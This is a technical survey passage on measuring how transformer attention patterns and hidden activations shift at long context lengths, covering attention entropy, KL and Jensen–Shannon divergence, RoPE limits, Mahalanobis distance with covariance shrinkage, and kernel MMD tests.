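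One correction is to divide the entropy $H$ by its maximum, $\ln n$. Vasylenko and colleagues define dispersion through this ratio and prove that under softmax it approaches 1 as $n$ grows if the scores stay within fixed limits. Another option is the difference $\ln n - H$, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (defined below) between the attention weights and uniform attention. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) averages this difference over the tokens of an answer and uses the result as one feature per head. The difference can be compared between contexts without matching their tokens.

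Neither correction works for every head. The table gives the values for four heads that follow a simple rule as the context grows from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

| The head attends equally to | $H$ | $H/\ln n$ | $\ln n - H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.00 → 3.00 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 5.32 → 7.40 |
| $\sqrt{n}$ tokens | 4.16 → 5.20 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 4.16 → 5.20 |
| 1 per cent of the tokens | 3.71 → 5.79 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 4.61 → 4.61 |
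| all tokens | 8.32 → 10.40 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

If a head always attends to 20 tokens, its raw entropy correctly shows no change as the context grows, but the ratio of entropy to its ceiling falls misleadingly. Such heads seem to be common. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots the entropy of every head against the ceiling, for a model without position encoding that had been adapted to 8K tokens. Entropy in the lower layers came close to the ceiling, but most heads had the same entropy at all positions.

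Some evidence also suggests that the reach of some heads grows with the context. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) tests GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace* and estimates that a head can separate only about 6 per cent of the tokens before its attention behaves as if the weights were uniform. GPT-2's contexts are short, so it is unclear whether the same share would hold at 100,000 tokens. It is safest to report each head's raw entropy next to $\ln n$ and see which rule the head follows at lengths where the model works.

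Averaging attention entropy over heads hides the differences between them. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) reports that some heads have an entropy below 0.00001 nats for every query, so nearly all their weight is on one token, while in other heads the entropy varies with the query. If entropy stays the same in half of a layer's heads and rises by two nats in the other half, the average rise is one nat, although no head changed by that amount.

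The theorem that entropy must eventually rise is also weak at practical lengths. Han and colleagues proved that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the entropy is at least $\ln n - 2B$, because no weight can exceed $e^{2B}/n$. With $B = 5$, this guarantees only 0.4 nats at 32,768 tokens. A head with that range of scores can still put about 40 per cent of its weight on a single token, or about 77 per cent on five, so how much entropy rises in a real model must be measured.

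### Comparing two attention patterns

Attention entropy does not depend on which tokens get the weight. If a head moves 90 per cent of its attention from the right sentence to a wrong one of the same length, its entropy can stay the same.

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, show that attention entropy can stay low even as attention shifts away from nearby tokens. They trained small models and recorded the entropy and the total attention separately for different ranges of distance, such as 10 to 100 tokens back and 100 to 1,000 tokens back. In standard attention, the weights spread out as the context grew. A known remedy, multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the context length, kept the entropy down, but the share of attention on the latest 100 tokens still fell quickly.

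To detect such movements, a researcher needs to compare the two patterns themselves. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For weights $p_j$ in a long context and $q_j$ in a short one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The formula assumes that item $j$ is the same thing in both contexts, but the 500th tokens of two different documents are unrelated. If the long context has tokens with no counterpart in the short one, $q_j$ is zero for those tokens and the divergence is infinite.

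One way around this is to drop the identity of the tokens and keep only the distance between them. *ACC* (2026), a study of training on the records of software agents, divides the distances into 32 intervals of equal width and adds up each head's attention in each interval. Equal widths work well in that study because it compared two models on texts of the same length. They work poorly for comparing texts of different lengths, because an interval covers 128 tokens of distance in a 4,096-token text and 1,024 in a 32,768-token text. Fixed boundaries at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, like those of Anson and colleagues, mark the same distances at any text length.

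Computing the full attention matrix also takes a lot of memory. At 131,072 tokens, a single head's matrix has about 17 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. The fast attention routines in common use don't return this matrix. A few hundred rows, one per selected query, are enough for most purposes.

Where the same final passage follows both a short and a long prefix, the tokens of the passage do match. A researcher can then keep those tokens separate and lump everything outside this shared window into a single item. Let $w_P$ and $w_Q$ be the total attention inside the window in the long and the short context, and let $P_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{in}}$ be the weights inside it, rescaled to sum to one. The divergence splits into parts:

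$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = w_P \ln\frac{w_P}{w_Q} + (1-w_P)\ln\frac{1-w_P}{1-w_Q} + w_P\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{in}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{in}})$$

The last term measures how attention is rearranged within the passage, and the others measure dilution, which is the attention the passage loses to the prefix. Suppose a head gives the passage 80 per cent of its attention after a short prefix and 50 per cent after a long one, and the proportions within the passage stay the same. The divergence is then 0.22 nats, all of it from dilution.

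In the first layer, only dilution is possible. The passage's hidden states do not depend on the prefix yet, and with fixed rotation speeds neither do the scores between its tokens, so the last term must be zero apart from rounding. Any rearrangement in later layers must come from hidden states that the longer prefix has already changed.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It compares each pattern with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

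$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention patterns lies between zero and $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. It requires matched items, and two patterns with no overlap always score $\ln 2$, so it works best on weights grouped into distance bins or taken from a shared window.

In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this divergence to compare Llama-2's attention at 8K tokens, twice its training length, with that of Llama 3, which had trained on longer text. They reported a divergence of 2.57 for unmodified Llama-2, 2.29 with position interpolation, 1.72 with YaRN and 1.68 with a third method that raises the base. The measure cannot exceed 0.69, so these figures must be on another scale, which the paper does not explain, and only their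 order means much. That order fits the paper's finding that the modified models kept a low perplexity on longer text. But Llama 3 differs from Llama-2 in more than its training length, and without a baseline within Llama-2's training length, we can't tell how much of the divergence comes from those other differences. The paper also found that retrieval errors tend to occur where entropy is high, which a later section discusses.

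### What happened when Llama-2 ran past its limit

Han and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration that shifted attention can break a model. They attributed the failure to distances between tokens that the model had never seen, attention over more tokens than it had ever handled, and the special role of the first few tokens, which occupy their own region of activation space. A head that can no longer attend to those first tokens cannot produce the kind of outputs that later layers received in training.

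One experiment ran Llama-2 on academic papers cut to 8K tokens and recorded each head's maximum attention logit at each length. The average of these maxima across heads rose much higher once the text passed the 4K training length. Attention entropy also increased, roughly with the logarithm of the length, as its maximum possible value, log n for n tokens, would suggest.

The remedy, LM-Infinite, changes attention without retraining the model. Each token may attend only to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, up to the training length (4,096 tokens for Llama-2). Any distance between tokens that exceeds the training length is treated as equal to it. On academic papers of 8K tokens, this lowered Llama-2's perplexity from about 8,500 to 3.3, slightly better than the unmodified model's 3.8 at 4K.

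Han and colleagues tested each part of the remedy alone on the original LLaMA, which was trained on sequences of 2K tokens. When they only restricted which tokens were visible, the model broke down as soon as the text passed the training length. Under that restriction, only the first few tokens are at unseen distances, so even a few such tokens can ruin the predictions. When they only capped the distances, the model did not collapse at once, but its predictions grew steadily worse. They attribute this decline to the growing number of tokens, though the loss of token order may have contributed, since the cap makes all tokens beyond the training length appear equally far away.

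This is better evidence than a correlation between entropy and perplexity, because it comes from changing the attention and observing the effect. However, it is evidence about fluency, not about whether the model can use long text. LM-Infinite keeps attention normal largely by hiding the middle of the document. When the test was to find a passkey in 6K to 16K tokens, Han and colleagues had to let the higher layers attend to five extra tokens from the middle. Llama-2 then found 81 per cent of the passkeys, compared with none without LM-Infinite and 44 per cent when they cut the text to its last 4K tokens.

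Developers now extend training to contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a collapse this abrupt rarely happens within advertised context lengths. Most long-context failures today involve distances between tokens that were covered in training.

### Failures at distances that training covered

Han and colleagues also proved that for a head to keep distinguishing new distances as the text grows, its scores must increase without limit. But for a fixed query and key, a RoPE score is a sum of cosines multiplied by the sizes $|z_n|$, so it cannot exceed $\sum_n |z_n|$. With enough tokens, some distances must therefore get nearly the same score, whatever the model was trained on.

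Two papers from 2026 develop this into a theory of RoPE at long range. Du, Harris and colleagues argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that when the base is raised, a head distinguishes tokens better but loses the ability to distinguish positions, and that adding heads and layers does not fix this. Wu, Du and Peng, whose theory of context limits was mentioned earlier, provide measures of both weaknesses that apply to a real model's queries and keys.

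The measure of positional sensitivity is how much the score changes when the key moves by one token, relative to the overall size of the terms:

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1) - S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_n |z_n|^2}}$$

A head for which $g$ is close to zero cannot distinguish neighbouring positions. To measure the other weakness, they take one query and two keys and compute the margin $D(m)$ by which the preferred key outscores the other when both are at distance $m$. The reversal probability is the share of distances in the context at which $D(m)$ is negative, meaning that position alone has reversed the preference.

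The slow pairs change so little from one token to the next that they contribute almost nothing to $g$. The fast pairs do contribute, but across many distances their sum behaves like random noise with a mean near zero and a variance of about $U^2/2$, where $U^2$ is the sum of $|z_n|^2$ over the fast pairs. If the slow pairs give the preferred key a constant lead of $c$, noise of this size reverses the preference at about 8 per cent of distances when $c = U$ and about 24 per cent when $c = U/2$.

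A pair acts like noise only if it makes many turns within the context window, so more pairs count as fast in a longer context. The simpler criterion of one full turn shows the trend. With a base of 10,000, 46 pairs complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens, and 60 do within 32,768. Some pairs that keep a preference steady in a shorter context therefore begin to disturb it in a longer one. This is why, under the paper's conditions, no single head can avoid both weaknesses beyond a certain length.

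Wu, Du and Peng saved the queries and keys from an ordinary run and recomputed the scores at every distance in the window. This isolates the effect of position because the content stays fixed, and it requires no filler text or further model runs. They ranked 49 task settings by whether reversal or insensitivity was the greater problem. Reasoning tasks mostly leaned towards reversal, while multi-key retrieval tasks leaned towards insensitivity. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.66.

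They then weakened, froze or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, following the ranking for each task. Accuracy improved in 63 per cent of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65 per cent for Llama, by up to 25. But for each setting they tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best result, so gains on new examples would probably be smaller. The results support the idea that fast pairs matter for long-context errors, but do not establish that the two scores predict which individual texts a model will get wrong.

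### From attention weights to attention outputs

A change in the attention weights affects the rest of the model only through the head's output, which is the weighted average of value vectors. An average over more tokens usually varies less. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) formalized this in a proposition about how the output changes as the sequence gets longer.

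The analysis assumes a fixed query, sequences of $N$ tokens drawn independently from the same distribution over a finite vocabulary, and value vectors that average to zero. Under these assumptions, the variance of each output coordinate across sequences goes to zero as $N$ grows. The reasoning is similar to the law of large numbers. A fixed vocabulary bounds the scores, so each token's share of the weight goes to zero and the output converges to a constant that is the same for every sequence. This happens even if the value vectors do not average to zero. When the weights are all of order $1/N$, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $N^{-0.5}$, so going from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens would divide it by about 2.8.

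The assumptions don't hold for real text because words depend on the words before them and RoPE treats each distance differently. Li and colleagues therefore measured one coordinate of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B, over 100 sequences at each length $N$. For random tokens with the position encoding removed, the standard deviation fell roughly as $N^{-0.5}$. It also clearly fell for random tokens with the encoding and for ordinary sentences, but it didn't follow that law.

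This experiment provides limited evidence about long contexts for two reasons. It covers one coordinate in one layer, and a head in a later layer that attends to a few relevant tokens may behave differently. The sentences were also within the model's training range, as Li and colleagues point out, so Llama has learned to handle outputs that shrink with length. These outputs depart from the training distribution only when they shrink further than they did during training.

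Mahalanobis distance can miss shrinkage entirely because the outputs move towards the centre of the reference sample instead of away from it, as the next section explains. Comparing the variances directly is a simple way to detect it.

Vasylenko and colleagues measured a related loss by extending a sequence by one token and comparing the final vector of the last token before and after. With softmax attention, the gap between the vectors quickly shrank towards zero as the sequence grew, so the vector barely reflected the extra token. With α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, the gap persisted up to 128K tokens. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen and that it depends on softmax. Because they built the sequences to expose the effect, it doesn't show how often ordinary documents cause it.

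Li and colleagues tested whether the shift in attention outputs causes errors. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of up to 16 items. One task was to find the item with the highest value, and the order of the items made no difference, which ruled out position as a cause. Accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent at 16 items to 44.2 per cent at 4,096. As expected, the average of the coordinates within each output vector had moved and their spread had shrunk, so the network that turned these outputs into answers was receiving inputs unlike those it had trained on.

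They then trained the same model with layer normalisation directly after attention. Layer normalisation rescales each output vector so that its coordinates have a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. This largely stabilised both statistics. Accuracy at 4,096 items rose to 49.2 per cent, a difference that persisted over 100 training runs. On a second task, looking up an entry in a dictionary, accuracy rose from 38.7 to 44.1 per cent.

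The model lost 55 points between 16 and 4,096 items, and layer normalisation recovered five of them. The shift in the mean and overall spread of the outputs therefore does some harm, but correcting it leaves about nine tenths of the loss, probably because rescaling cannot restore information. When attention spreads over thousands of items, the correct item contributes only a small part of the average, and normalisation enlarges that part and the rest by the same factor. The variance of individual coordinates across sequences kept shrinking with or without normalisation.

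Another experiment partly supports this reading. Li and colleagues sharpened the attention weights at test time, which gives the right item a larger share before the averaging. On the first task, sharpening alone raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 44.2 to 54.2 per cent, twice the gain from normalisation, and combining the two raised it to 58.9 per cent. But on the dictionary task, sharpening alone did not improve accuracy (38.6 per cent).

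The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the models with layer normalisation were trained with it and may have learned different weights. Full-size language models already normalise their hidden states in every layer, though usually not at this point, and they have many heads that can specialise. Still, the toy model shows that two sets of outputs can match in mean and variance even when one has lost most of the information the task needs.

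## Mahalanobis distance from the reference activations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state is from the mean of the reference sample, relative to the sample's spread in that direction. It accounts for how coordinates vary together, unlike comparing the variance of one coordinate at a time, as Li and colleagues did with attention outputs. Each token gets its own distance, so a researcher can test whether the tokens with unusual distances are the ones where a probe or the model fails.

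### The squared distance and its expected value

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each of the $d$ coordinates and the covariance of every pair. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state $h$ is

$$M(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

The formula comes from putting all directions on the same scale. The principal components of the reference sample are directions at right angles to each other along which its activations are uncorrelated. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$, and $y_i$ the coordinate of $h-\mu$ along it. Dividing each $y_i$ by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and adding up the squares gives

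$$M(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, because the two coordinates rarely have opposite signs.

For a token from the reference distribution, the expected value of $y_i^2$ is $\lambda_i$, so each term averages 1 and the squared distance averages $d$, which is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is true of any distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the activations are also Gaussian, the squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, about 91, and roughly 95 per cent of tokens fall between 3,920 and 4,270. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, and a few very large ones can widen this range a lot.

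The distance also has a simple link to the Gaussian probability density $p$:

$$-\ln p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} M(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every token, so a token with a larger distance is always less probable under the Gaussian. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, used this improbability to detect grammatical errors. They fitted a Gaussian to the hidden states at each layer of three older language models and scored each sentence by adding up $-\ln p$ over its tokens. They tested the models on 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The best model, RoBERTa, gave the unacceptable sentence the higher score 83 per cent of the time.

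### Scoring one layer

The procedure for one layer has five steps:

1. Split the ordinary documents at random into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping each document whole.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the fitting set's tokens at the reference positions.
3. Regularise the covariance matrix, which means adjusting it so that its inverse is stable.
4. Score the held-out tokens. Their distances provide the within-length baseline.
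5. Score the long-context tokens with the same mean and covariance, and compare them with the held-out tokens.

The choice of layer affects what the distance can detect. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that errors of inflection, such as "the boy eat the sandwich", raised RoBERTa's scores from layers 3 and 4 onwards. Most errors of meaning, such as "the house eats the sandwich", did so only from about layer 9. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, intermediate layers give a better signal than the last layer alone, and it averages the distances across those layers. A single average is convenient for flagging a shift, but finding the layer where the shift begins requires the separate distances.

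In the lower layers, the distance also depends heavily on the token's identity. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that rare tokens were far from the mean there in all three models, and that this effect faded towards the upper layers. Long texts with more unusual names or code could therefore seem shifted in the lower layers because of their vocabulary. Scoring the same passage once after a short prefix and once after a long one avoids this problem.

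A normal distance does not guarantee that the text is normal according to the model's predictions. In one set of sentence pairs, one sentence was plausible and the other was odd, such as one in which prosecutors accused sheriffs, rather than defendants, of a crime. RoBERTa's word predictions favoured the plausible sentence 94 per cent of the time, but the distance-based score did no better than chance.

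### Why the fitted tokens are a poor comparison

The held-out set is needed because comparing the long-context tokens with the tokens used for fitting shows a shift even when there is none.

If the covariance is the average of the squared deviations over all $n$ fitted tokens, their squared distances average exactly $d$, whatever the data look like. The average is the trace of $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance, and that product is the identity matrix. An average of 4,096 on the fitted tokens is therefore no evidence that the fit is good. For a fresh token from the same Gaussian distribution, the expected value is

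$$\mathbb{E}[M] = d\,\frac{n+1}{n-d-2} \approx \frac{d}{1-d/n}$$

This follows from the known mean of an inverted sample covariance matrix. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 10,000 independent tokens, the expected squared distance of a new token from the same distribution is about 6,940, 69 per cent more than the average for the fitted tokens.

| Independent reference tokens | Average for fitted tokens | Average for fresh tokens |
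|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 22,700 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 |
| 20,000 | 4,096 | 5,150 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,270 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 4,110 |

The inflation comes from directions whose variance the sample underestimates, because their terms grow by more in total than the terms for overestimated directions shrink. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 10,000 tokens range from about 0.13 to 2.69 along the sample's principal components. A fresh token's squared coordinate still averages 1 along each component, so dividing it by the estimated variance gives a term that averages 7.7 where the estimate is lowest and 0.37 where it is highest.

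Held-out tokens have the same inflation as long-context tokens, so comparing the two removes the false shift. Some noise remains because the worst-estimated directions influence the score most. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, which makes the inflation larger than the formula predicts for that number of tokens.

About 100 independent tokens per dimension are needed to keep the inflation below 1 per cent, or roughly 410,000 tokens for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Studies often use far fewer. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or 15,000 tokens for 768 dimensions. At 20 tokens per dimension, the distance is inflated by at least 5 per cent. The inflation mattered little in their test, because both sentences in a pair had nearly the same length and were measured against the same fit. It would matter in a study that compares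 distances with the theoretical value $d$.

The covariance matrix has no inverse when there are no more tokens than dimensions. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) suggests this may be why Mahalanobis distance did worse than other methods in its tests.

### What regularisation hides

The usual remedy is covariance shrinkage, which pulls the estimated variances towards their average $\tau$:

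$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I, \qquad \tau = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The widely used Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. The distance depends on the inverse of this matrix, so it is worth checking that the chosen $\alpha$ also gives held-out reference tokens a high likelihood. A simpler variant adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance, as *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) does for the internal states of a control system.

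Shrinkage reduces the weight of directions in which the reference activations barely vary. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and the long context moves activations by ten standard deviations along a direction with a variance of 0.001. Without shrinkage, this movement adds 100 to the squared distance. With shrinkage, it adds about 1, which is hard to detect in a sum of 4,096 terms. A probe that relies on that direction could still fail. A later section gives a bound relating the distance to the change in a probe's score.

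A few dominant directions make this worse by raising $\tau$. Delisle and Tan measured the dominant component in Pythia-160M at short context lengths. It raises the average variance to about eight times the average over the other components, so even a modest $\alpha$ can flatten most of the differences between them. Shrinkage also changes the expected value of the distance, so the benchmark has to come from the held-out tokens instead of $d$.

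The alternative is to keep only the top $k$ principal components. This needs far fewer tokens, since 10,000 tokens are enough to estimate a few hundred variances quite well, but the distance no longer measures movement outside those components. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tries this version alongside the full distance. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, combines projection with shrinkage.

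Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, give an example in which the discarded components held the signal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 types, then tested whether the distance could detect requests of other types. After fine-tuning, the familiar requests formed tight clusters close to a 150-dimensional subspace. The unfamiliar ones stood out mainly in the components after the 150th, so keeping only the top 150 would have removed most of the evidence. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so it may not hold for general language models. The experiment also varied topic rather than context length, and a later section covers which components change with context length.

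A third option is to ignore the covariances and keep only the variance of each coordinate. This requires estimating 4,096 numbers instead of about 8.4 million, but it misses unusual combinations of values, like the point $(1, -1)$ above. In the grammar test by Li, Zhu and colleagues, ignoring the covariances lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 83.0 to 75.5 per cent.

### Activations that move inwards

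Activations that contract towards the reference mean have smaller distances, so researchers can miss this shift because they usually treat a large distance as a warning and a small one as reassuring. If every deviation from the mean halves, the average squared distance falls to a quarter, from 4,096 to 1,024. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference distances then flags 1 per cent of reference tokens but almost none of the contracted ones.

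A study should therefore report both tails, for example the shares of long-context tokens below the 0.5th and above the 99.5th percentile of the held-out distances. But even two tails can miss a combined change. If the long-context activations have mean $\mu_L$ and covariance $\Sigma_L$, their average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_L) + (\mu_L-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_L-\mu)$$

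The first term measures the change in spread, and the second measures the movement of the mean. If the spread halves and the mean moves by a squared distance of 3,072, the total is 4,096 again. For Gaussian activations, the distances would also vary less than in the reference sample, so fewer tokens would fall in either tail. Reporting the terms separately shows both changes.

Activations could plausibly contract in long contexts. Li and colleagues' results for random tokens without position encoding imply that the spread of an attention output roughly halves each time the length quadruples. In their toy model, the outputs were tightly concentrated at 16,384 items, and accuracy had fallen to 20.8 per cent. A test that flagged only large distances could have missed this failure, because contraction reduces the distance. But the outputs' mean also drifted, which would have increased the distance,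 and Li and colleagues did not compute the total distance. The output of one attention layer is only part of the sum in the residual stream, so any contraction there is probably weaker.

### Reference activations in several clusters

The formula summarises the reference sample by its mean and covariance. If the activations form two equally sized clusters at $-10$ and $+10$, each with a variance of 1, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. A new activation at 0 is far from both clusters, but its distance is 0, the lowest possible. An activation at the centre of either cluster has a squared distance of about 1.

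In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found several clusters in the hidden states of translation models, and they blame these clusters for the weak performance of Mahalanobis distance in some of their tests. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text scores higher than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The distance scored 0.92 for text in the wrong language, 0.84 for unfamiliar kinds of dialogue and 0.78 for unfamiliar domains such as medicine and law. The distance still works to some degree, and their plots alone do not establish that clusters caused the weaker results.

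Other evidence suggests that clusters matter less. When Li, Zhu and colleagues replaced their single Gaussian with a mixture of up to 16 Gaussians, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed between 82.7 and 84.9 per cent. But they scored individual tokens in pairs of almost identical sentences, so both sentences usually fell near the same clusters. Comparing code with novels would be a harder test of the single Gaussian.

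For long-context work, part of the problem is avoidable. Excluding the opening tokens of each text removes one separate cluster. If genres also cluster, a researcher can give each genre its own mean $\mu_c$ and use the smallest of the resulting distances:

$$M(h) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Podolskiy and colleagues did this with the 150 types of request, using one covariance matrix for all of them. The method requires labelled groups, which most collections of general text lack.

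Darrin and colleagues also tested whether removing unfamiliar sentences improves average translation quality. They set a threshold that removed 20 per cent of familiar sentences. When the domain changed, this threshold removed 63 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences, but the average quality score for the rest barely moved, from 43.3 to 43.1. The distance detected the change of domain but did not identify the sentences the model translated badly. When the language changed, removing 60 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences raised the score slightly, from 18.3 to 20.6.

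### Subtracting the distance to a background

Some activations are far from every reference sample, perhaps because they contain rare words. Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to remove this general rarity by subtracting the distance to a second, broader distribution:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(h) = M(h;\, \mu, \Sigma) - M(h;\, \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

The background mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ come from a large and varied body of text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared the plain and relative distances on a model they had fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles, with general web text as the background. When the unfamiliar inputs were news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.65 and the relative distance 0.83. For informal stories from Reddit, the plain distance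 reached 0.97 and the relative distance 1.00.

The method also failed in one case, on legal text given to a translation model. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.51, about chance, and the relative distance did worse, at 0.39. Ren and colleagues point out that the legal text shared much of its vocabulary with the training data. All these tests concern changes of topic, source or style.

If the reference and background have the same covariance, the squared terms in $h$ cancel and the relative distance becomes a constant minus $2(\mu-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$. Only movement along one direction then affects the score. The score is therefore good at distinguishing BBC articles from general text, but a large shift in other directions can go undetected. In practice the covariances differ, so the squared terms cancel only partially.

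The choice of background matters especially when studying length. If both distributions come from short texts, a change that long context causes in every kind of text will raise both distances, and subtracting one from the other will remove much of the effect under study. A background that includes long texts preserves more of the effect, but the researcher has to collect activations at those lengths in advance. The threshold should be set using held-out reference tokens rather than at zero, because the difference in distances omits the term $\ln|\Sigma| - \ln|\Sigma_0|$ that a comparison of Gaussian likelihoods would add.

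Ren and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each text before scoring it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages them over the tokens of a model's answers, and recommends treating the resulting distances as signs of familiarity rather than of confidence. Averages over more tokens vary less, so pooling can make distances shrink as texts get longer even if the individual tokens' activations are no closer to the reference mean. With an intra-class correlation of 0.05, the variance of a coordinate's average falls by almost half between texts of 20 tokens and texts of 1,000. A study of context length should score tokens individually or average the same number at every length.

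### Evidence on context length

No published study seems to measure the Mahalanobis distance of a language model's hidden states as its context grows. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the closest method, computing the distance between groups of hidden states sorted by string length. But string length there is a property of the task, not the number of tokens before the current one.

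Studies that do vary the context have used other measures. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) adds information to a prompt over successive rounds and uses cosine similarity to track how the hidden states change. The drift grew at first and levelled off after about five to seven rounds. In Llama-3 8B, the drift at round 15 was 0.21 when the added text was relevant and 0.20 when it was irrelevant. The paper also reports that the risk of false statements rose with the drift. Both rose with the number of rounds, so this does not show that drift predicts errors better than context length does.

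*LongReD* (2025) also measures cosine similarity between hidden states, but it compares a model before and after training for a longer context. This comparison isolates the effect of changing the weights, not the effect of giving the same weights a longer text.

Evidence from recurrent models suggests that distance alone would be a poor guide to failure. These models carry a state with a fixed number of values from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) finds that in Mamba-2, a small recurrent model, the state's magnitude grows with position and its distribution changes beyond the training length. An intervention called State Passing helped the model handle longer text, even though its states were larger at almost every position. The paper attributes the failure to the change in distribution after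 the training length, not to the states' magnitude. Magnitude is not Mahalanobis distance, but a similar caution applies to the reference sample. A study that compares a model before and after such an intervention has to fit a new mean and covariance for each version, or it may mistake the states of the working version for a harmful shift.

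## Kernel distances and classifier tests

If long-context activations split into clusters but keep the reference sample's mean and covariance, their average squared Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. Kernel distances and classifier tests can detect such a split because they compare whole distributions, but they need a sample of long-context activations rather than a single token.

### What a kernel compares

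A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two activations are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $b$ determines how quickly it falls. Its value is 0.61 for two activations one bandwidth apart and 0.01 for two activations three bandwidths apart.

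Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average similarity between them. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give its square as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between the averages of any one function over $P$ and over $Q$, with the kernel limiting how sharply the function can vary.

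With $m$ reference activations $x_i$ and $n$ long-context activations $y_j$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

The sums within each sample leave out the comparison of each activation with itself, which always scores 1 and would raise the estimate. Without these comparisons, the estimate can be slightly negative when the distributions are equal or nearly equal.

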